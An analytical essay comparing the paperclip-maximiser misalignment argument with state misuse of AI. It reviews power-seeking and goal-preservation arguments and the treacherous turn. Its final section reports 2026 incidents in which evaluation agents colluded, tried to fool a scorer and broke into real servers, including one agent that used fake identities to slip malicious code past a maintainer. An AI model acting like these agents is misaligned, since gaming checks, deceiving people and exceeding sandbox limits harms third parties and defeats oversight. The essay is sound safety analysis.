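# The paperclip maximiser and AI misuse by states as rival priorities for safety work

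## What is being compared

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment in which a very intelligent machine destroys humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it famous, and people who work on AI safety use it to explain misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend. Critics complain that the story draws attention away from the fact that governments already use AI to attack, coerce and repress people. Others answer that this misuse is the smaller danger. The disagreement matters because researchers, money and political attention are all scarce.

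Both worries made the news in the same week of September 2026, and both came out of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. Coxon, a mathematician, had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his warning that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Both men said that current models pose no threat of extinction.

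Coxon gave up money to issue this warning, since he left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. So his warning is both testimony about what insiders fear and a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet. Hubinger's reply makes the testimony believable but gives less support to the forecast, since colleagues can share a mistake.

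Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on attempts to use Claude for harm between December 2025 and August 2026. Actors linked to several states used the models for spying, surveillance of dissidents and weapons software. The report is evidence of actual events, because Anthropic could examine the users' sessions. But the attributions are the company's own, and it chose the most notable and novel cases, so the report can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is.

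In the paperclip story, somebody builds a machine far more intelligent than any human being and gives it the single goal of making as many paperclips as it can. The machine gets rid of people, without malice, because they might switch it off and because their bodies and cities contain atoms it could use to make paperclips.

In state misuse, a government, or a group working for one, uses an AI system to attack, coerce or repress people. The system works as its operators want, and they intend the harm. AI adds speed, reach and skilled labour that the government would otherwise have to hire or do without.

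### Four kinds of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to handle the most severe dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means systems that match very skilled people across a wide range of mental work. The paper divides the ways AI can do harm into four areas according to their cause, and especially who intends the harm, because guarding against a hostile person takes different tools from guarding against a hostile machine.

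| Area | What happens | Key driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker gets an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | A coding system whose real goal is to get its code accepted plants a vulnerability that lets it skip review |
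| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing it | The real world is complex | A system that runs a power grid burns out a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from the dealings of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault | Incentives and culture | AI systems take over more and more political and economic decisions until people have gradually lost control |

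Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" to cover anything contained in an AI system's internals or training, including a learned bias that the model could not put into words. A model that jokes about death to someone at a funeral, with no way to tell where they are, has made a mistake, while one that flatters its users because flattery earned good ratings in training is mildly misaligned. Shah and colleagues also note that the areas overlap, since a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company that built it.

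Misalignment in this sense ranges from flattery to deceptive alignment, which the DeepMind researchers fear most. A deceptively aligned system pursues a long-term goal of its own, knows that people want something else, and deliberately takes power away from them. As of April 2025, Shah and colleagues had not yet observed training produce an unintended long-term goal, and they rated this possibility anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

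The paperclip maximiser would be even further beyond the paper's scope. It is a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. The paper covers systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults on non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for future work. So people can take misalignment seriously, and write at length about preventing it, without having a paperclip maximiser in mind.

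State misuse fits the table badly because the DeepMind definition of misuse covers only uses that go against the developer's wishes. A government that trains its own model to track dissidents is the developer, and one that buys such a model from a willing supplier has the developer's approval, so neither would count. Shah and colleagues mention AI surveillance and dictatorships that entrench themselves, but they class both as structural risks, which they leave out of scope. That makes sense for a company that wants to know what its engineers can fix, but it is a poor way to assess what governments do with AI. Misuse is better defined here as any deliberate use of an AI system by a person or organisation to cause harm, whatever the developer wanted.

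### Like with like

The popular comparison between the paperclip maximiser and AI misuse by states is uneven because it sets a thought experiment against a class of real events, with dates and victims. The thought experiment illustrates a mechanism, and nobody forecasts a literal paperclip maximiser.

Comparing the paperclip maximiser with state misuse of AI makes it too easy for both sides to win the argument. Critics of the paperclip example point out that no one is going to build such a machine, but that leaves open whether a system with a sensible purpose could learn the wrong goal in training. Defenders point out that extinction is worse than stolen emails, which compares the worst case of one risk with a mild case of the other.

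The fair comparison is between misalignment and state misuse, over the same period and at the same severity. Here, a catastrophe means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, except where a cited author sets another threshold. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. State misuse might therefore cause an existential catastrophe with comparatively few deaths, if it led to a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

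One well-formed question is whether misalignment or state misuse is more likely to kill a million people by 2040. Others could replace a million deaths with extinction, or with harms of the size already on record, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to all three.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, come close to a comparison of this kind. They argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, and that AGI which does what people want creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Both risks involve the same kind of system and the same order of harm. However, they consider misuse by anyone, including terrorists as well as armies, so only part of the misuse risk they describe comes from states.

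People say "near-term" when they mean concrete and "speculative" when they mean distant, which confuses when a harm would arrive with how good the evidence for it is. According to IBTimes Australia, Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. That forecast is near-term but speculative, since by his own account current models lack the abilities it depends on.

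The opposite case is a surveillance platform that, according to Anthropic, a consultant built with Claude's help for Mali's state intelligence service. It covers roughly 25 million SIM cards and can keep files on people indefinitely. If a later government searches those files for enemies in 2050, the harm will come decades from now, but the means for it already exist.

Misalignment has concrete cases as well. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into another company's infrastructure. Coxon said they did it entirely of their own accord and called such events warning shots.

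### Whose misuse?

A state actor is a government body, such as an army, police force or intelligence service, or anyone who works for one. This includes contractors and proxies, which are militias or hacking groups that a government pays, arms or directs. A private person who merely shares a government's aims is not a state actor.

Any count of state misuse will include uncertain cases, because an investigator sees an account, a language and a list of targets, and has to infer the employer from them. Anthropic has high confidence that two units behind 16 banned accounts are linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. It has only medium confidence that one Chinese monitoring operation was the work of a contractor with government clients. It classes a Russian team that was building attack drones as freelancers because it could not verify the team's claim of funding from the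 Ministry of Defence. If that claim is true, the case is probably state misuse rather than private misuse.

Misuse is even harder to define, because the answer tends to depend on which government is involved. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a good test case, since neither party is a foreign intelligence service and both say they are protecting Americans.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited two uses in its contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes them from the court's opinion as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. The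 company refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

In remarks reported by Tom's Hardware, Amodei said the government can buy data on ordinary Americans from brokers and then have AI combine it into a single profile of each person without a warrant. He was worried about this kind of surveillance, which may well be legal. He also said that AI cannot make judgments as humans do and is not ready for use in fully autonomous weapons.

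The Pentagon rejected any limits a private contractor might impose, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The department was also concerned that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an active operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's commentary *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had already refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

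On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under one statute, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, the designation made under another. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns adversaries, while the one in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", with or without hostile intent. Anthropic wants the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. On 18 November the government urged the court not to, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The litigation concerns what a department may do to a supplier and does not settle whether profiling citizens in bulk is misuse.

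Suppose the department did build those profiles. If Amodei is right about the law, this would not be misuse under a test of legality. Under the definition in Shah and colleagues, it would be misuse if the department used Claude, because Anthropic forbids it, but not if the department built the same profiles with a supplier that allows it. A test of harm would at least give the same answer in both cases, and it has to apply to every government alike, since a government can make its own repression legal. Anthropic's contract wording would fail that standard too, because the surveillance ban, as the court quoted it, covers only Americans.

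Even a test based on harm is hard to apply in war. Anthropic lists as misuse an Iran-linked actor's use of Claude to compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces. The US military reportedly also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, a claim that the Romanian newspaper Adevărul attributes to Al Jazeera in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Officials in Caracas and Washington would classify these two cases differently. Anthropic supplied the American military under contract and bars users in Iran and China, so its list of misuse will probably be weighted towards cases involving America's rivals.

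Using AI to repress dissidents or attack civilians counts as misuse whichever state does it. Military uses against other armed forces are better counted separately, so that people can include or exclude them depending on their view of the war.

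## The paperclip argument, premise by premise

The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's short 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions paperclips only twice. The first mention is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence would differ from other technologies, and it illustrates Bostrom's point that artificial minds need not have human motives. He thinks a superintelligence could plausibly be content to serve humanity, or one particular person, and never want to rebel. He finds it equally possible that one would care only about making as many paperclips as it can and would resist any attempt to change that goal. He does not explain how a machine would acquire such a goal.

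Later in the paper, the paperclips result from an accident. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also describes a deliberate failure, in which the people who build or commission a superintelligence have it serve only themselves. So the worry about powerful people using AI for their own ends was there from the start, although Bostrom did not single out governments. He thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence soon and with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers, such as a war fought with advanced nanotechnology.

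People still disagree about what kind of mistake the story illustrates. Many read it as a story about a badly worded instruction, in which somebody asks for paperclips without specifying what else matters. AI researchers call this an outer alignment failure. According to a historical note on the LessWrong Wiki, the reference site of a forum where people discuss AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the subject, has since said that he meant to illustrate a failure of inner alignment. In that version, people give the machine one goal, but it develops a different one through its internal processes, and the result looks arbitrary to them. An older LessWrong Wiki entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, fits the bad-instruction reading better, since its moral is that designers must program human values into the machine or program it to work them out. Bostrom's sentence about a design mistake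 doesn't settle which reading is right. The difference matters because better wording could fix a bad instruction but not a goal that nobody wrote down.

### Five premises

Bostrom flagged most of his claims as speculative and, as J. Dmitri Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), never set out the full argument for expecting catastrophe. The version pieced together from his papers and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* needs five premises. In the table, a "final goal" is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

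| Premise | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality thesis | Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Possibility |
| Instrumental convergence | Agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation | Likelihood |
| Omitted values | The machine's goal leaves out much of what people value | Likelihood |
| Resistance to correction | The machine would try to stop people from changing its goal or switching it off | Likelihood |
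| Decisive advantage | The machine would be so capable that nobody could stop it | Likelihood |

A thought experiment can show that something is possible, because one coherent example is enough, but it can't show how likely it is. If all five premises are only claims about what might happen, the conclusion is only that a catastrophe might happen. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether misalignment deserves more attention than state misuse.

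### Any goal, any intelligence

Bostrom (2012) gave the standard statement of the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and argues that an agent can use this skill to pursue any goal. He allows for minor exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

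The natural objection is that a truly intelligent being would see that paperclips are not worth pursuing. Bostrom answers with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could lack what it needs to grasp them and still be a formidable planner. This is a good answer because the argument requires only a capable machine, which need not be wise.

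Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a modest claim. He says in a footnote that it concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence any particular goal might be hard in practice. To argue that a superintelligence would be dangerous, people often add the assumption that its goal is a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave room for humanity. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, says the classic arguments rely on this stronger version of orthogonality. Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument but says it is fair to doubt, since a machine trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives.

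Bostrom also thought in 2012 that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That was reasonable when researchers imagined writing the goal by hand. Developers now train models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a rough copy of human aims may be easier to produce than the single goal of making paperclips.

### Why a paperclip maker would want power

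In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. He described "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them, including a drive to improve themselves. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis and listed five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goal, becoming smarter, inventing better technology and acquiring resources.

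Bostrom also explains why a machine might not stop at a modest stock of resources. Once it can build a space probe that copies itself, it can colonise much of the universe with roughly the resources needed for one launch. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of space for defences and extra computing. He adds that agents without such technology, or with rivals as powerful as themselves, may not find expansion worthwhile.

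The weak point is the step from "useful to have" to "likely to pursue". Gallow remarks that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that to support a forecast of catastrophe, one must show that many agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently lost control, not just that power helps with many goals or that many agents will seek some of it.

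Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and picks the path with the greatest total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Nobody knows which rewards a future machine will have, so they take a set of rewards, shuffle them among the states in every possible way, and count how many shuffles favour each choice.

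In a simple example, a machine can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room with two places and settle in whichever it prefers. The rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. In two of them, the 3 is assigned to being off, and the machine does best to shut down. In the other four, the 3 is assigned to a place in the room, and a patient machine does best to stay on. If the room had 99 places and all the rewards were different, shutting down would be best in only one in a hundred assignments.

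In Thorstad's statement of the general theorem, if one choice offers a copy of every future that another offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second. Turner and colleagues infer that most such agents would avoid being shut down. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that look far ahead will tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

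*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a counterexample showing that the result is not true by definition. The paper defines power, roughly, as the reward an agent can expect if it acts in the best way available from its position. In the counterexample, one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3, but the move towards greater power is the best choice only a third of the time.

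Thorstad's most telling objection is a thought experiment about a place he calls Dreamland. In the theorem, shutdown loses because it is a single state. Thorstad replaces it with a huge network of harmless states, which the machine can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most shuffles of the machine's rewards favour going there. Either the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible machine would value a thousand ways of counting sheep no more than one. In the second case, we can't infer much from the number of states about whether the machine would avoid shutdown either. Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on a shuffled version of them. The shuffles matter only if training could easily have produced those other rewards, and developers do not choose goals at random.

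Gallow gets different results because he allows the machine to have desires about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to eliminate humanity. If both kinds of desire are random, the machine is equally likely to prefer either act in a one-off choice between two. With more options, or a series of decisions, Gallow finds three tendencies: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, since the machine can't be sure what it will decide once it is more intelligent. Gallow concludes that these results support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best.

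Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them. He proves that agents with random goals lean towards power when one option clearly offers more of it. Staying alive usually does, and so does getting free information. But in many pairs of options, neither clearly offers more power than the other.

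Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1 in 4 and leaves each of the others at 1 in 12. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first option, because it is then certain to avoid that outcome, whereas the second leaves a 1 in 12 chance of it. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. The choice depends on what the agent wants, so nobody can predict it just by asking which option brings more power.

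This difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because almost any agent would want to be able to bring about almost anything. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence better predicts the behaviour of a machine with a good chance of taking over than that of one among many powerful rivals. The premise is then much less independent than it looks, because its strength depends on whether anyone could get a decisive advantage.

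### Leaving out what people value

The machine gives no weight, when it plans, to values that nobody included in its goal. The older LessWrong Wiki entry gives examples of goals that are worthier than making paperclips but go equally wrong. A machine could eliminate cancer by vaporising everybody, or maximise smiles by reshaping people's faces. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to run the trials.

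Real training has produced much smaller failures of this kind. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It put a bucket over its head, saw no dry tomatoes, and stopped watering. Another agent, meant to open chests with keys, came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This second failure is closer to what Yudkowsky says the paperclips were about, because the agent learned the wrong goal from a suitable reward, whereas the tomato agent's reward was itself wrong.

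Thorstad does not think such cases come close to a catastrophe. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A disaster requires a machine that cares so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept their permanent disempowerment. The known failures are far milder, and many come from very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, understand what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours. It refused, explaining that the point was to save lives.

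But a machine with quite different goals could understand the question just as well and give the same answer. In his 2014 book, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal better, and it may hide this idea until nobody can stop it. Thorstad's test is therefore good evidence against the danger of a badly worded instruction, because a model that understands the intention is less likely to follow the wording to a disastrous result. It is much weaker evidence about a goal that emerged by accident during training.

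### Exactly one million paperclips

People often suggest putting an upper limit on the goal. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. As AI Frontiers retells the story, the machine makes them but, because it may have miscounted, eventually turns the solar system into equipment for counting more accurately. The number is not important. Bostrom used 32 paperclips in 2012, and *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter of his book, uses ten.

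If success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, its expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability) equals its confidence that it has succeeded. Suppose each round of checking cuts its remaining doubt to a tenth. The last column shows what happens if each round also lowers the agent's utility by 0.00001.

| Confidence before and after the check | Gain in expected utility | Gain after the cost |
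|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.009 | 0.00899 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 0.0009 | 0.00089 |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | 0.00009 | 0.00008 |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 0.000009 | −0.000001 |
| 99.9999% to 99.99999% | 0.0000009 | −0.0000091 |

Without the cost, an agent that is 99.9999% sure it has finished still gains 0.0000009 by checking again. That gain is tiny, but nothing else the agent could do has any value to it, so it keeps acting. With the cost, it stops, because even complete certainty would add only 0.000001, a tenth of the cost of another check, and it would already have stopped at 99.999%.

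So a limit on the number of paperclips does not limit the effort that a maximiser will put into making sure of them. The example doesn't establish that a real machine would behave like this, because it depends on further action being free. Bostrom says as much in a footnote: the agent goes on only if there is no relevant cost and nothing better to do. Almost anything else the agent cares about will supply a cost, such as time, electricity or another job. Gallow's example is a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building an empire would only delay the milk. (After the delivery it might start checking, so a deadline would be safer than "as soon as possible".)

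A penalty for each check is not a complete solution either. A fixed penalty of 0.00001 stops the endless checking, but it doesn't limit the harm a single check can do. An agent that was 99% sure could still gain almost 0.01 from one check that used up a country's electricity, and the penalty would still be only 0.00001. The penalty would have to rise with the damage, and to define damage, someone would still have to work out what people value.

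### Resisting correction

An agent judges a proposed change of goal by the goal it has now. If engineers want to switch a paperclip-making machine to staples, the machine can foresee that there will be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. In 2003 Bostrom presented this as good news, since a machine that starts out friendly would want to stay friendly. But a machine given the wrong goal by mistake would have the same reason to keep it.

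Goal preservation holds up best of the items on Bostrom's list, because even Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean towards it. It has exceptions, several of which Bostrom gives himself. For instance, an agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. A machine that still depended on people for electricity and repairs could therefore have reason to accept correction, or at least to appear to.

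An AI might only appear to have the goals we want, a problem Bostrom later called the treacherous turn. While it is weak, the AI cooperates, and does so better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning. If this is right, good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of good goals. That makes the premise hard to refute, since we would expect the same good behaviour from an AI that was hiding bad goals. But an AI would have to become good at hiding its goals before anyone caught it trying, and incidents with present-day agents bear on how likely that is.

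Thorstad also objects that resistance to shutdown comes at the wrong point in the argument. It explains why people could not easily stop a machine already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try. An AI system that avoids being switched off so that it can finish a spreadsheet has a fault that needs fixing, but it is far from seeking world power.

### Nobody to stop it

In 2003 Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence would quite possibly have no rivals and could bring about almost any outcome. He pointed to its better planning, the weapons and other technologies it might invent, and the fact that software costs next to nothing to copy. He also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. In the Oxford Martin School interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he claims that most final goals would lead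 to humanity's destruction "if the agent were capable enough to fully achieve those goals". The danger therefore depends heavily on whether an agent would become that capable.

Salib has argued in AI Frontiers that a rational AI might not want to build a more powerful version of itself because, like today's developers, it couldn't guarantee that the new system would share its goals. This objection sets two of Bostrom's premises against each other. The more an AI wants to protect its goal, the more careful it should be about the rapid self-improvement that was supposed to put it far ahead of everyone else.

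An AI might solve that problem and then go ahead. The story also doesn't strictly need runaway self-improvement. The older LessWrong Wiki entry suggests that one system of fairly ordinary intelligence could use some narrow trick to take over a society that had already handed most of its work to machines. That is possible, but the entry doesn't show that it is probable.

### Models that do not maximise

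Most of this argument assumes a machine that maximises one fixed goal. The AI Frontiers essay objects that language models are nothing like that. According to the essay, they learned by imitating human text, their aims in conversation seem vaguely human, and they became excellent at reasoning without turning into maximisers. The essay says it is hard to imagine a chatbot consuming the world while it counts and recounts its user's paperclips.

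Some theorists answer that any sufficiently advanced AI will end up behaving like a maximiser. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines the usual argument for this, which is that if an agent's choices don't fit the maximising pattern, someone can lead it into a certain loss, perhaps through a series of bets that each look good to it, and that training should weed such agents out. Tarsney uses the maximising assumption in his own proofs but says he is sceptical of this defence of it. Bostrom had already pointed out in 2012 that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by being inconsistent. Even an agent that does maximise something need not maximise anything as simple as paperclips, and what it maximises could include human welfare.

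A better answer comes from the way developers now train their models. According to the AI Frontiers essay, reasoning models go through a second stage of training that rewards long chains of reasoning when they reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned in a similar way to play board games, using strategies that people sometimes find incomprehensible. Imitation made the models behave more like humans, and this newer training may reverse that. The essay dates from May 2025 and its examples are OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's r1, so it describes an early stage of the change. Its objection works well against the paperclip maximiser as a picture of the chatbots of that time, but is much weaker as a forecast about later systems.

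### Without the paperclips

A less dramatic version of the argument does not assume a single fixed goal, a goal drawn at random or an overnight takeover. Developers judge AI systems mostly by results they can check. A system can get good results while pursuing something slightly different from what its developers intended, and the difference may show only in an unfamiliar situation. If the system works unsupervised, extra money or access will often help it finish a task, and human correction will sometimes get in the way. How much harm follows depends on how far its goals differ from the intended ones, what other goals it has, and whether people can still step in.

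Thorstad sets out a more careful version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, before attacking it. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. He also argues that it will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people on a scale that disempowers humanity. The paperclip story lacks the premises about incentives and deployment. In Carlsmith's version, people release a flawed system because it looks useful, which a company in a hurry or a government that fears its rivals could easily do. Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking still apply, but the objection that the AI would have to be absurdly single-minded is much weaker here.

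Machines whose aims are roughly human also pose a danger. As the AI Frontiers essay points out, people have human aims and still fight wars over scarce resources. Salib and his co-authors expect AI systems and humanity to compete in a similar way. They propose letting sufficiently capable systems hold property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that cooperation brings more benefit than violence. This approach is very different from specifying the perfect goal, and it would make little sense for a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips.

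None of this shows that catastrophe is the default outcome. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, but his theorems don't establish that probability or any other. He most wants to know how likely an AI is to try to take power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have severe consequences for it. Present and near-future systems are probably in that position. The likelihood depends on what goals training produces, so a theorem about randomly chosen goals can't determine it.

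## What incidents with current AI agents show about misalignment

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. The incidents are useful evidence about which goals and habits training produces. Investigators could read each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts.

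### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities, but it had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

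The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and roughly 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a software store they all used. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

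The trouble started with impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they spent days trying to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by handing in their answers.

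The agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about this scorer. On 10 July one agent found working login details that users had left exposed online, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own code on the company's servers. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

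METR used AI agents to sort the reasons given by 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. Most gave several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
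| Reset the software they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Around 60 of the attacking agents were mainly after the scorer, and roughly 30 were mainly after solutions. OpenAI's report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for answers to steal. METR's version is more convincing, because many agents were already sure that their task had no solution. However, GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the agents by motive, and METR did not have time to check the results carefully. About 5% of the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and METR found that the model often sided with the agent whose record it was reading.

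### Two other sets of tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found similar behaviour in its own tests later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

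In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this one effort, so they are not 19 separate incidents.

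AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs led to break-ins at three real organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

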